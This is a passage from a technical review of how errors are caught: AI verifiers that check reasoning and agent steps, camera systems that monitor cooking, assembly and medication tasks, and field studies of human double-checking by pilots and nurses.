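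These results date from October 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, which probably score higher. The test also contains a far higher share of faulty solutions than most real work would. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 correct solutions. At that rate, if only 1% of solutions were faulty, about 6% of the solutions it flagged would actually be faulty.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

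In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject steps, which they call strictness. A verifier can accept wrong steps if it is too lenient or reject correct ones if it is too strict.

Zhou and colleagues began by reading what a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote when it misjudged a step. In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. The verifier went over the step's reasoning again without redoing the arithmetic, and accepted the step. In other cases it treated a quibble about wording as an error. The researchers suspected that the model had settled on a verdict before it wrote its assessment, and that the assessment mostly justified that verdict.

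To test this, they looked at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state as it writes. They had the verifier judge each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times and kept those in which it sometimes accepted the wrong step and sometimes correctly rejected it. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the model began to assess that step. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

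strictness direction = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a wrong acceptance.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden state while the model worked made it stricter, and at the best setting it wrongly passed a third fewer faulty solutions. A second direction, derived in the same way from correct solutions, made the model more lenient and cut wrongful rejections by 57%. The written assessments changed too. In the example above, the model worked out x + 59 and pointed out the mistake. This is fairly good evidence that much of the verdict is determined before the model starts writing its assessment.

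Making a verifier stricter on every solution has the same drawback as lowering a person's threshold in a search for rare targets. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to estimate, from the hidden states, whether the whole solution was correct. Their method makes the verifier stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right.

With this method, a verifier called FARE-20B found 59 of the 158 first errors in Hard2Verify, up from 45, and accepted 34 of the 42 correct solutions, up from 32. Its score rose from 41.5 to 51.1. Changing only the threshold would normally improve one rate and worsen the other, so the gain in both suggests that the model's hidden states held information about correctness that the model did not use in its verdicts. The verifier still failed to locate the other 99 errors. On ProcessBench, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score only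 from 69.9 to 72.3, about as much as a majority vote of four judgements, but with a quarter of the computing.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

In 41 of the solutions it flagged, GPT-5 put the first error at the wrong step, and strictness does not explain why. This may be because an error can look harmless when it is made and become obvious only through its consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two points the error's origin and exposure.

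One example is a five-step explanation of why a ten-year-old boy has diabetes. Step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 make reasonable statements about genes and the immune system. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that increases urine. A verifier that checked the steps in order flagged step 5, but the label puts the first error at step 2. The example is not entirely convincing, because it is hard to see how an early claim about causes would lead to the wrong substance in step 5, and the two errors may be separate. Either way, someone who corrected only step 5 would leave the first error in place.

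Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), works in three stages:

1. It asks two questions about each step: whether the step follows from what came before, and whether the next step can rest on it. If the answers are yes and no, something is wrong nearby.
2. It splits that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again, in case the steps were just too coarse.
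3. It draws up a list of up to five steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one in turn, and checks whether the rewritten step fits with its neighbours. It then chooses the likeliest origin.

The researchers tested PRO on 450 medical explanations, half of them with a planted error. Using Qwen2.5-32B, the method that checks steps in order located 62 of the 225 errors and accepted 184 of the 225 correct explanations. PRO located 90 errors but accepted only 160 correct explanations. It found 28 more errors but also raised 24 more false flags, which would be a poor trade-off where errors are rare. On school arithmetic, the same model located no more errors with PRO than without it.

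The clearest support comes from an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable length. PRO scored slightly lower than checking in order on the shortest version (98.4 against 99.4) but higher on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). One would expect this if errors in longer chains show up further from where they began.

PRO relies on later steps, so it can't stop an error as it occurs. A check that runs during the work needs something else to compare each step with. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a verifier checks each step in answering a question against ten supplied source passages. If the passages don't support the step, the verifier explains why and the solver tries again before moving on.

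Using a separate verifier to check the models' steps raised the share of right answers by 8.8 percentage points on average across five models. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The comparison favours the separate verifier because Kwon and colleagues had trained it on 11,500 examples of this task, while the models checking themselves had no such training. The passages also always contained the evidence, which makes errors much easier to see than in a search where the right document may be missing.

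### Agents that use tools

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's booking system. Some of its errors can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting a file, so catching them immediately matters more. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how well verifiers judge an agent's steps. It contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, including web research, software function calls and customer conversations under a company's rules. Experts labelled all 8,509 steps.

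A line of algebra either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, and a verifier can judge it from the page alone. But whether an agent's action is right may depend on a company's policy, what the customer meant, or facts the agent should have looked up. In one run, for example, the agent believed a customer's claim without using the tool that could have confirmed it. An action can also be reasonable and still achieve nothing, as when an agent opens a valid web address and the page fails to load. Repeatedly trying the same address is an error, though.

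The experts used three labels: +1 for a correct step that makes progress, 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, and −1 for a wrong or harmful one. Later steps that depended on an error also got −1 until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. The value of a search may become clear only when the agent uses the result several steps later. Verifiers were worst at judging the 0 steps, which they often labelled +1.

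Two experts working separately gave the same label to 89% of steps, but both could see labels suggested by three AI models. A new group that labelled 100 runs without seeing any suggestions agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. The suggestions may therefore have influenced the experts, but the influence can't have been overwhelming, since the final labels matched the models' labels only 67% to 72% of the time.

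The table shows scores from the March 2026 paper. The last column is the share of runs in which the verifier named the right first error or correctly found none. It is plain accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the harmonic means above.

| Verifier | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
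| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 58.9% | 44.4% |

The best verifier was wrong about the first error in a third of the runs. Accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower in the longest quarter of the runs, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since March 2026, so the best accuracy is probably higher now.

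TIPS helped much less here than in mathematics. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B Instruct at finding the first error only from 42.5% to 45.0%. Even that gain is uncertain, because Fan and colleagues had measured 44.4% for the same model without the training. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the reported gain was from 41.5% to 46.0%, but Fan and colleagues had also measured 46.0% without the training. Differences in how the two papers ran the test may be about as large as the effect of the training.

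The TIPS paper gives examples of the looser link between steps and outcomes mentioned in the last section. An agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored without getting anywhere. Such a run may have no single step that is clearly wrong. Omissions are especially difficult for a verifier that labels steps, because there is no step to label.

Imperfect step labels can help a model choose among finished runs. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, in thinking mode, choose the best of eight attempts at each research task. It chose a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. But these percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, in which case the difference would be four tasks.

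### What the written reasoning leaves out

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ask when a right answer deserves trust. They distinguish four outcomes by whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is valid. A silent reasoning failure is a right answer with invalid reasoning, for example because two arithmetic errors cancel out. The reverse also happens, for example when a model calculates correctly but copies the wrong option from a list.

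A verifier can catch a silent failure if the invalid step is in the text, but not if the text is sound and the model reached its answer in another way. Suppose the syrup problem from the last section was in a model's training data, and the model memorized the answer, 11.25 ml. It then writes out the four correct steps because that is how solutions usually look, and every step passes the check. The weakness would show only if the problem were changed, for example to a child weighing 20 kg, and the model still answered 11.25 ml instead of 12.5 ml. Such failures lie outside the observable share described earlier, so reading the same text more carefully won't find them. Qwen3-8B's assessments mostly justified a verdict already reached, which shows that a verifier's own explanations can have the same weakness.

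Shukla and colleagues propose a score that looks for further signs. It has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- how credible the individual steps are
- how well the reasoning supports the answer
- how often the model gives the same answer when it solves the problem again
- how similar its reasoning is across the attempts that reach the most common answer

For the second part, the method changes one important claim in the reasoning, predicts how the answer should change, and tests the prediction. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on that claim. The total score is a weighted geometric mean, so one low score reduces it sharply. With equal weights, three parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 52 out of 100, while a plain average would give 70.

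The paper describes a plan to test the score on two sets of mathematical problems but has no results yet. Shukla and colleagues say the score measures whether the text and the answer agree, not the model's internal computation. A model from a different family reads the altered reasoning and gives the new answer, so the score can show whether the written steps lead a reader to the answer, but not whether the original model used them. Solving the problem again also has a limit, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time.

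## Tests of cameras and AI that watch people carry out a task

A system that watches a person work receives only video, without the separated steps that a verifier gets from a written solution. It has to work out which step the person is doing, when the step ends and whether it was done correctly. It has to do this during the work, because a warning helps most before the next step begins.

### From video to alarm

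Most of these systems divide the video into steps, track which steps may come next, compare what the person did with what was allowed, and raise an alarm when the evidence of a mistake crosses a threshold. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for a workbench, where one overhead camera films a person assembling a pneumatic piston.

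The system monitors marked areas of the picture, such as the box that holds each part. It decides that someone has reached for a part when the pixels in an area change and the person's hand is there. It needs both signs because an arm sweeping across the bench also changes pixels. A file lists the stages of the task, some in a fixed order and others, such as fitting the tie rods, in any order. At each stage, the system checks that the person has the right part, that it is the right way round, and that the hand moved much as an expert's did. If the score is too low, the stage fails and the screen shows a reason, such as a wrong tool.

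### Errors of order and errors of execution

In an ordering error, a person skips, repeats or misplaces a step. *ESTANet* (Lee, Ghoddoosian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tightening all the legs of a table before inserting the cross support. Each action looks right by itself, so the error can be detected only by knowing which steps came before. In an execution error, the person does the step itself incorrectly, as when a cook adds sugar instead of honey.

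A system built to find one kind of error can miss another. PREGO, a method from 2024, recognises the current step and compares it with the step that a language model predicts. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) point out in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* that PREGO doesn't flag a badly performed step if it recognises the step as the predicted one.

ESTANet tries to detect both badly executed steps and steps done in the wrong order by having four small networks identify the current action. Two are ordinary and two are more sensitive to unusual details, and each pair has one network with a short memory and one with a long memory. All four are trained only on correct work, on which their answers tend to match. Different answers from an ordinary network and a sensitive one may mean the step was badly executed, while different answers from a short-memory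 network and a long-memory one may mean the order was wrong. The system flags an error when the answers differ in at least three of the four comparisons.

### A test that a clock can pass

*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in the usual test for systems that work on live video. The test cuts each recording at the person's first mistake. The system divides what remains into steps, and the last step counts as its report of a mistake. The test is scored with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls with both missed mistakes and false alarms.

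The mistake is therefore always the last event in the recording. Wen and colleagues wrote a rule that outputs two events at fixed times and labels the second a mistake. It scored 1.00 on both standard datasets without using the video. A published method that uses the video had scored 0.54 and 0.47.

Cutting the recordings also removes most of the mistakes. In the full version of one of these datasets, which shows people assembling objects, 73% of the 707 mistakes follow an earlier one and so go untested. These may well be harder to judge, since the work has already departed from the instructions by then. Of the 47 people in that dataset's test videos, 35 also appear in its training videos.

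Wen and colleagues instead score whole recordings, including those without mistakes, and limit how many false alarms a system may raise per minute of correct work. They set the alarm threshold on separate recordings. They also compare every system with three rules that don't use the video. One rule uses the number of steps so far, another uses the time elapsed, and the third uses how often people in the training videos made a mistake at that point.

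### PROVIA's two records

Wen and colleagues' PROVIA system uses video from a head-mounted camera. One network estimates the chance that the current step has just ended, and the system marks the step as finished once that chance reaches 50%. The system also builds a map of the procedure from recordings of correct work, showing which steps may follow each state of the work. It merges two states if the same steps tend to follow both.

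While the person works, PROVIA keeps a record of every step they finish and a separate record of how far the task has correctly advanced. For each finished step, it estimates the probability that the step was correct, a mistake, or a correction of an earlier mistake. Only a correct step advances the progress record.

An example from Feldman and colleagues helps explain why. A recipe says to pour water into a bowl of oats, but the cook pours it into an empty bowl by mistake, then tips it over the oats. If the mistake advanced the system's record of progress, the system would treat the oats as already wet. It would then flag the repair as an error, and would accept the cook heating dry oats. If the mistake were missing from the record of actions, the system could not account for the bowl of water used in the repair. Entering the mistake only in the record of actions lets the system recognise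 the repair and still require wet oats before heating.

To decide when to raise an alarm, PROVIA compares how likely a mistake seemed before the step with how likely it seems afterwards:

evidence = odds of a mistake after the step / odds before it.

It then updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × evidence.

Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10% before a step (odds of 1 to 9) and 25% after it (odds of 1 to 3). The odds have tripled, so the evidence is 3. Two such steps in a row raise the total from 0 to 3 and then to 12, and a reassuring step with evidence of 0.5 would then lower it to 6.5. Several mildly suspicious steps can therefore trigger an alarm together. After an alarm, the total returns to zero, but both records stay unchanged.

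### How much PROVIA catches

The table shows the share of mistakes caught in two datasets, CaptainCook4D (cooking) and HoloAssist (mixed everyday tasks). For each limit on false alarms, the last two columns give the best result from three other video systems and the best from the three rules that don't use the video.

| Task and limit on false alarms | PROVIA | Best other system | Best rule without video |
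|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, 0.1 a minute | 15.4% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Cooking, 0.5 a minute | 60.0% | 60.5% | 53.2% |
| Cooking, 1 a minute | 83.9% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Everyday tasks, 0.1 a minute | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Everyday tasks, 0.5 a minute | 12.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Everyday tasks, 1 a minute | 21.0% | 9.9% | 13.9% |

The 83.9% in cooking is much less impressive than it looks, because counting steps does almost as well. A step in these recordings takes about a minute and almost a third of the steps contain a mistake, so a system allowed one false alarm per minute can flag nearly every step.

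Going by the dataset's average, an hour of cooking contains about 57 steps and 18 mistakes. At the strictest limit, PROVIA would catch about three of the mistakes and raise about three false alarms, which is a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of about 92%. An hour of the everyday tasks contains about 1,160 much shorter steps and 61 mistakes. PROVIA would catch two of those mistakes and raise about five false alarms.

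On a third dataset, of assembly work, PROVIA caught 9.8% of mistakes at the strictest limit, while a rule based only on elapsed time caught 29.4%. No system beat all three rules on this dataset at any limit. These results are weak evidence about assembly in general, because the test contained only 17 mistakes and the researchers had only four for setting the threshold.

Removing PROVIA's records one at a time shows that some matter more than others. Without the record of actions, its catch rate in cooking at the strictest limit fell from 15.4% to 11.2%, below the best other system. Without the record of progress, its ranking of steps from most to least suspicious got slightly worse on everyday tasks and slightly better on cooking. Wen and colleagues explain that their maps had few branches, with at most 1.18 possible next steps on average, so a place on the map gave little information beyond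 the number of steps done. Each cooking map was also built from only about four flawless recordings of the recipe. Tracking correct progress separately makes sense, but these datasets provide little information for it to use.

When PROVIA catches a mistake, it usually does so early enough to be useful. With false alarms limited to 0.5 a minute, 82% of its catches in cooking and 89% in everyday tasks came before the next step. The typical delay after the mistake ended was 9.3 seconds in cooking and half a second in everyday tasks.

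### Giving the system the instructions

PROVIA learns what is correct from recordings and never reads the recipe. Feldman and colleagues gave a model the written instructions too. It looks at the last five seconds of video and extends this stretch by five seconds at a time until it finds a finished step. It then names the instruction that the person was attempting, says when the attempt began and ended, and labels it as correct or as one of four other types:

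- a modification, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon
- a slip, which here means any step that fails to achieve its goal, whatever the person intended
- an addition, such as raisins that are not in the recipe
- a correction of an earlier slip

They tried this with one model doing everything and with three models in sequence, where the first identifies the step, the second finds its start and end, and the third judges it. The table covers 58 test videos of five recipes, with counts calculated from the published percentages. A flag counts as wrong if it gives the wrong type of error or the wrong time, so some wrong flags may still point to a real problem.

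| Error | Number in test | One model: found | One model: wrong flags | Three models: found | Three models: wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 33 | 28 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Slip | 19 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Addition | 16 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 9 |

The three models run in sequence, so errors in the early steps spoil the later ones. If the step identifier names the wrong instruction, the last model compares the action with it. On slips, the last model scored 54.5 out of 100 when the earlier models were right, but 37.5 across all its attempts.

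The single model found 52 of the 68 mistakes (76%), far more than PROVIA caught in cooking at its strictest limit. Knowing the instructions probably helps, but Feldman and colleagues also used a much larger model, had 148 videos with mistakes or corrections in the same five recipes for training and validating it, and set no limit on false alarms per minute. Both teams replayed recordings, so nobody had the chance to act on a warning.

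As with AI agents, a skipped step leaves nothing to label, and the person may still do it later. The model therefore identifies skipped steps only at the end of the video, too late to catch them during the task. It counts an instruction as skipped if it never detected anyone attempting it, so a model can score well by failing to recognise steps. Before training, the same model flagged 100% of the skipped steps because it recognised so few steps of any kind.

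### A camera that looks for one error

University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes a much narrower system, which caught 99.6% of vial swaps with a specificity of 98.8%. Anaesthetists wear a small camera on a head strap as they draw drugs from vials into syringes. The system finds the vial and syringe in their hands, identifies the drug from each label and checks that the two match.

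In *A new set of eyes*, the researchers report that they filmed 13 clinicians in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals over 55 days, and evaluated the system on 418 draws. It identified labels about as well at a hospital whose videos were not used in training. Because fingers often cover the small print, the system relies on the size and shape of the vial and syringe, the colour of the cap and the size of the print instead of reading the text. It can recognise only certain drugs. A hospital that bought a drug from a new supplier, in a vial with a different cap, might have to retrain it.

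Several differences help to explain why this camera did so much better than PROVIA:

- It looks for one error, while a cook can go wrong in any number of ways.
- The right answer is always that the vial and the syringe match, so the system doesn't need to know what came before or what should come next.
- Both objects are in the person's hands at the moment that matters, whereas PROVIA has to work out where each step begins and ends.

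The mix of cases in the test was also unlike ordinary work. The two percentages are consistent with one missed swap among roughly 250 and two false alarms among roughly 170 correct draws. If so, more than half of the draws were swaps, and the researchers must have staged most of them. The sensitivity could still be accurate, but the test doesn't show what share of alarms would be false in practice.

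The University of Washington estimates that 5% to 10% of all drugs given involve an error, and that about a fifth of these errors are swaps, meaning a wrong vial or a mislabelled syringe. At the lower estimate, 1% of draws would be swaps. Out of 10,000 draws, the system would catch nearly all of the 100 swaps and raise about 119 false alarms, so a little under half of its alarms would be real. If only one draw in 1,000 were a swap, 8% of its alarms would be real.

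Another fifth of errors happen when someone gives a correctly labelled drug wrongly, for example by swapping two syringes, and comparing the vial with the syringe can't catch these. The system also doesn't check the amount, so it would miss a tenfold overdose of the right drug.

The camera has the great advantage of adding no work. In a survey of 109 anaesthesia staff, the typical respondent scanned or wrote down the drug label only 20% of the time. The system also has just enough time to give a warning. In 212 recorded injections, staff took an average of 9.9 seconds from picking up the syringe to giving the drug, and never less than two. The system processes an image in less than a fortieth of a second. But the published figures measure only how well it recognised errors on video, not whether a busy anaesthetist would notice the warning and stop.

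*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a version of the system with a buzzer, used in eight surgical sessions at a hospital in Uganda. The device's main parts cost about $100, and it runs on a battery without a network. The clinicians found it comfortable and reported no disruption. The pilot did not measure how many errors the device caught or how often it gave false alarms.

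### Helping people recover

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which displays text and diagrams over the wearer's view of the room. A language model first turns the instructions into a graph that shows which steps depend on which others. Every five seconds, another model identifies what the wearer is doing from recent video. If that action depends on a step the wearer hasn't done, the system reports a skipped step. It judges other errors directly from the video.

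The assistant makes a warning more prominent when the error threatens more of the remaining work. Each affected action gets a score r between 0 and 1, which is higher if the error is risky or if many later actions depend on this one. The scores combine as

impact = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Two affected actions with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 give an impact of 0.65. The warning covers what happened, why it matters and how to recover.

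Twelve people each made scrambled eggs and a scented candle, one with this assistant and the other with a version that used the same model without the graph. The graph helped most with skipped steps. With it, the assistant found 16 of 21 skipped steps and raised five false alarms. Without it, the assistant found 12 of 18 and raised 45 false alarms, often because it flagged a harmless change of order as a skipped step. For example, it told people to melt the wax before securing the wick, although either could come first. These counts exclude cases where the system misidentified the action, which happened in 10% of observations with the graph and 31% without it, so the real detection rates are probably lower.

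The researchers deliberately put out misleading ingredients, including cocoa powder in place of pepper, and one participant added the cocoa to the eggs. The full assistant explained the problem and told the participant to start again from cracking the eggs, whereas the plain version said only that there was an error. The plain version also caused an error when it kept telling one person to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the eggs ended up too thin.

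Participants rated the full assistant higher for helping them recognise and recover from errors. Ye and colleagues did not measure how quickly or how often people recovered, so they caution that the ratings are evidence of how well supported people felt. Some participants left decisions to the assistant when they were unsure, which could lead to automation bias.

Half of the participants said that some help came too late. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding an error five seconds after it happens has little practical value. A five-second limit seems too strict for cooking, where most of PROVIA's catches came before the next step despite a longer delay. It is too loose for an injection that may follow two seconds after someone picks up the syringe.

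### Cameras on the factory floor

Factories already use cameras on a much larger scale, usually to examine the product rather than the worker's movements. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes a kitchen-appliance plant in the US state of Georgia where the system stops part of the line and plays loud music if it detects a mistake such as the wrong gasket on an oven. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford system of more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that uses ordinary smartphones to check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator before the part moves on. Ford says the result can also go straight to a plant's error-proofing system and stop the line.

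WardsAuto reports that, by Ford's count, the cameras have made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems, or about one for every 375 inspections. The cameras' sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from these figures, which don't include how many defects the cameras missed or how many flags were false. According to press reports collected in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), Ford brought back experienced engineers because AI alone had not fixed its quality problems.

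Measurements from a working production line are harder to find, and the most detailed ones here come from a system's developer. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, Teknopar, installed at a cooker-hood factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, and a model marks possible defects for an operator to judge. The time to check a hood fell from 82 seconds to 61, the station needed one operator instead of three, and operators found the work less mentally demanding.

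The model was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it flagged the lit button symbols as defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable because an operator looks at every flag, but that check can't catch missed defects, which raise no flag. Operators also looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, so they had fewer chances to notice what the camera had missed. The paper gives no separate figure for missed defects, so readers cannot tell whether the line now lets more or fewer of them through.

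Delphin's team, at the research organisation Fraunhofer Italia, tested their own system for watching the worker in a laboratory. Eight people assembled and took apart the piston with full, partial or no on-screen guidance. They moved somewhat more smoothly and efficiently with full guidance, but the team detected no difference in how long they took or how many stages they failed. With only eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

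### What a camera cannot see

Some errors lie outside the observable share for any camera, however good the model behind it:

- **Force.** A bolt that someone has tightened by hand can look the same as one at the right torque.
- **Contents.** If a vial has the wrong label when it arrives, or holds the wrong strength, it will still match the syringe.
- **Temperature and other hidden states.** Ye and colleagues note that their headset can judge these only indirectly.
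- **Anything behind a hand or outside the frame.** Extra cameras help with this. Nardon, Messelodi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven visual monitoring of industrial assembly tasks*, combine several views and infer the likeliest action from what is visible.
- **Intent.** A cook who uses sugar instead of honey may have misread the recipe or may simply prefer sugar. The video is the same, but a warning is useful only in the first case.

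Other instruments can fill some of these gaps. The cooker-hood factory has a device that measures each hood's electrical grounding and power consumption, and a microphone for detecting unusual sounds. A wrench that records torque would show how tightly the bolt was fastened. But the system would have to ask a cook what they had intended.

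## Observation of routine checking in cockpits, wards and radiotherapy clinics

Experiments with planted errors show how well people check when asked to. To learn how often people skip a check in routine work, or do it in a way that could hardly find an error, researchers have to watch that work or go through its records.

Observers have no answer key, but they can compare what people do with the written procedure. They see only outward behaviour, so a nurse who glances at a label without taking it in looks the same as one who reads it. People may also take more care because someone is watching. Both problems tend to make checking look better than it is.

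### Sixty flights

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the monitoring pilot watches the instruments, reads out most checklists and makes set callouts, such as "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levels off. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines how well these safeguards work. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small. Dismukes and Berman call these "deviations" because some were not errors. For example, a pilot who makes a callout late in order to answer air traffic control first may have chosen well.

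Berman recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. The crew or someone else, such as a controller, caught and corrected 18% of them. The rate was 35% for the 314 deviations in flying procedures (such as setting a system wrongly), 14% for the 194 in the use of checklists, and 6% for the 391 in monitoring. The table shows some specific kinds of deviation.

| Deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
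| Misuse of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Failure to call for a checklist | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| System set wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Checklist used in place of the first setting-up | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 (1%) |

Pilots normally set their switches from memory, in a fixed sweep across the panels, and then read a checklist that covers the most important ones again. In the 48 cases in the second-last row, they skipped some or all of the sweep and set the switches while reading the checklist. They then looked at the switches on the list once instead of twice, and could miss the others entirely.

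### Why nobody notices a skipped check

A wrong setting often becomes obvious because the aircraft turns the wrong way or a controller asks what the crew is doing, but a skipped check has no visible effect. On one flight, the first officer correctly set a newly assigned altitude and called it out, but the captain was in conversation and didn't verify it. The aircraft did just what it would have done if the captain had looked. Someone could have caught the omission only by noticing that the check hadn't happened, and the captain, who had skipped it, was best placed to notice.

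Suppose first officers enter one altitude in 500 wrongly. A captain who never checks the entries then gets the same result as a careful captain 499 times out of 500. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots' checking habits can slowly weaken for this reason without the pilots noticing. Poor monitoring doesn't give pilots the immediate feedback that poor handling of the controls does.

The altitude callout shows how a reliable machine can lead people to skip a check. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this callout about a third of the time, often because a chime sounded at 1,000 feet before they spoke. The chime makes the callout seem unnecessary, but it doesn't sound when someone has set the automation wrongly and the plane isn't preparing to level off, which is when the crew most needs the callout.

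Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights. Of the 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. About 2% led to further errors, and 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or a wrongly configured system. They take this as a sign that the many overlapping safeguards work fairly well together.

Those safeguards can still fail together. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a shorter account of the study, describes a first officer who forgot to put a Boeing 737's pressurisation system into flight mode. The crew then missed the wrong setting in two checklists that covered it. In 2005, another 737 crew missed a wrong pressurisation setting in the same way, and all 121 people on board died.

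The most worrying deviations happened close to the ground. Airlines require a crew to break off a landing if the aircraft's speed, path and configuration are not within limits by a certain height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. Eleven of the 60 approaches were outside the limits at some point. Two crews corrected the problem in time and one broke off the landing, but eight continued below the required height while still outside the limits. All eight aircraft were within limits before they touched down, though one was not until 200 feet.

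### Seeing an error and saying so

When nobody corrected a deviation, Berman could not tell from his seat whether the other pilot had missed it or had seen it and kept quiet. Rank seems to affect how often pilots correct each other. As monitoring pilots, captains corrected 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. In earlier simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed too minor to mention, and second most often because they hadn't noticed it.

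This makes 18% a poor estimate of how well pilots detect errors. It doesn't separate errors that pilots missed from those they noticed but chose not to mention, and Berman recorded trivial matters that other observers would have left out. An earlier audit of airline flights reported that crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study reported 63%. The 35% for flying procedures is a better guide to errors that matter, but it also leaves out errors that a pilot saw and let pass.

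The total number of deviations should also be compared with the number of opportunities for error. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimated that the deviation rate was probably well under 1% of opportunities.

Deviations were concentrated in some flights, as errors often are. The number per flight ranged from 1 to 38. If all flights had carried the same risk, nearly all would have had between 6 and 26. Crews that deviated often before take-off also tended to deviate often after it (a correlation of 0.54). Pilots flying together for the first time averaged 22 deviations per flight, compared with 14 for other crews, but there were only eight such flights.

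Some of the spread may come from the observer. Berman found more checklist and procedure deviations in the aircraft he knew best, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check his notes against another observer's. He judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he would have missed many cases where a pilot faced the right switch without seeing its position.

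Berman also intervened at least once. A first officer swapped two digits of an assigned heading while the captain was busy steering onto the runway. Neither pilot noticed, and Berman spoke up because the aircraft might have turned towards other traffic after take-off. Without him, the error might have escaped detection.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a child's medicine before the first nurse gives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes the most detailed observation of this practice. Observers at an Australian children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded how each double-check went. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find the errors.

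The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always did one, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 3,296 cases (92.5%) the check was primed. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when one was done (odds ratio 0.89). The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that primed checks brought no benefit is a little too strong, because a study with only 231 doses for comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. The study also included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checks work.

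For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a double-check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check (an odds ratio of 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95). Because 0.71 lies well inside the interval for the compulsory checks, the two results may not differ, and they don't establish that only voluntary checks work.

The nurses also decided which doses to check, and those doses may have been safer anyway. For example, nurses asked for optional checks more often when they weren't multitasking. The invented figures below show what could happen if the check itself had no effect.

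| Conditions | Doses | Errors in checked doses | Errors in unchecked doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,000 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
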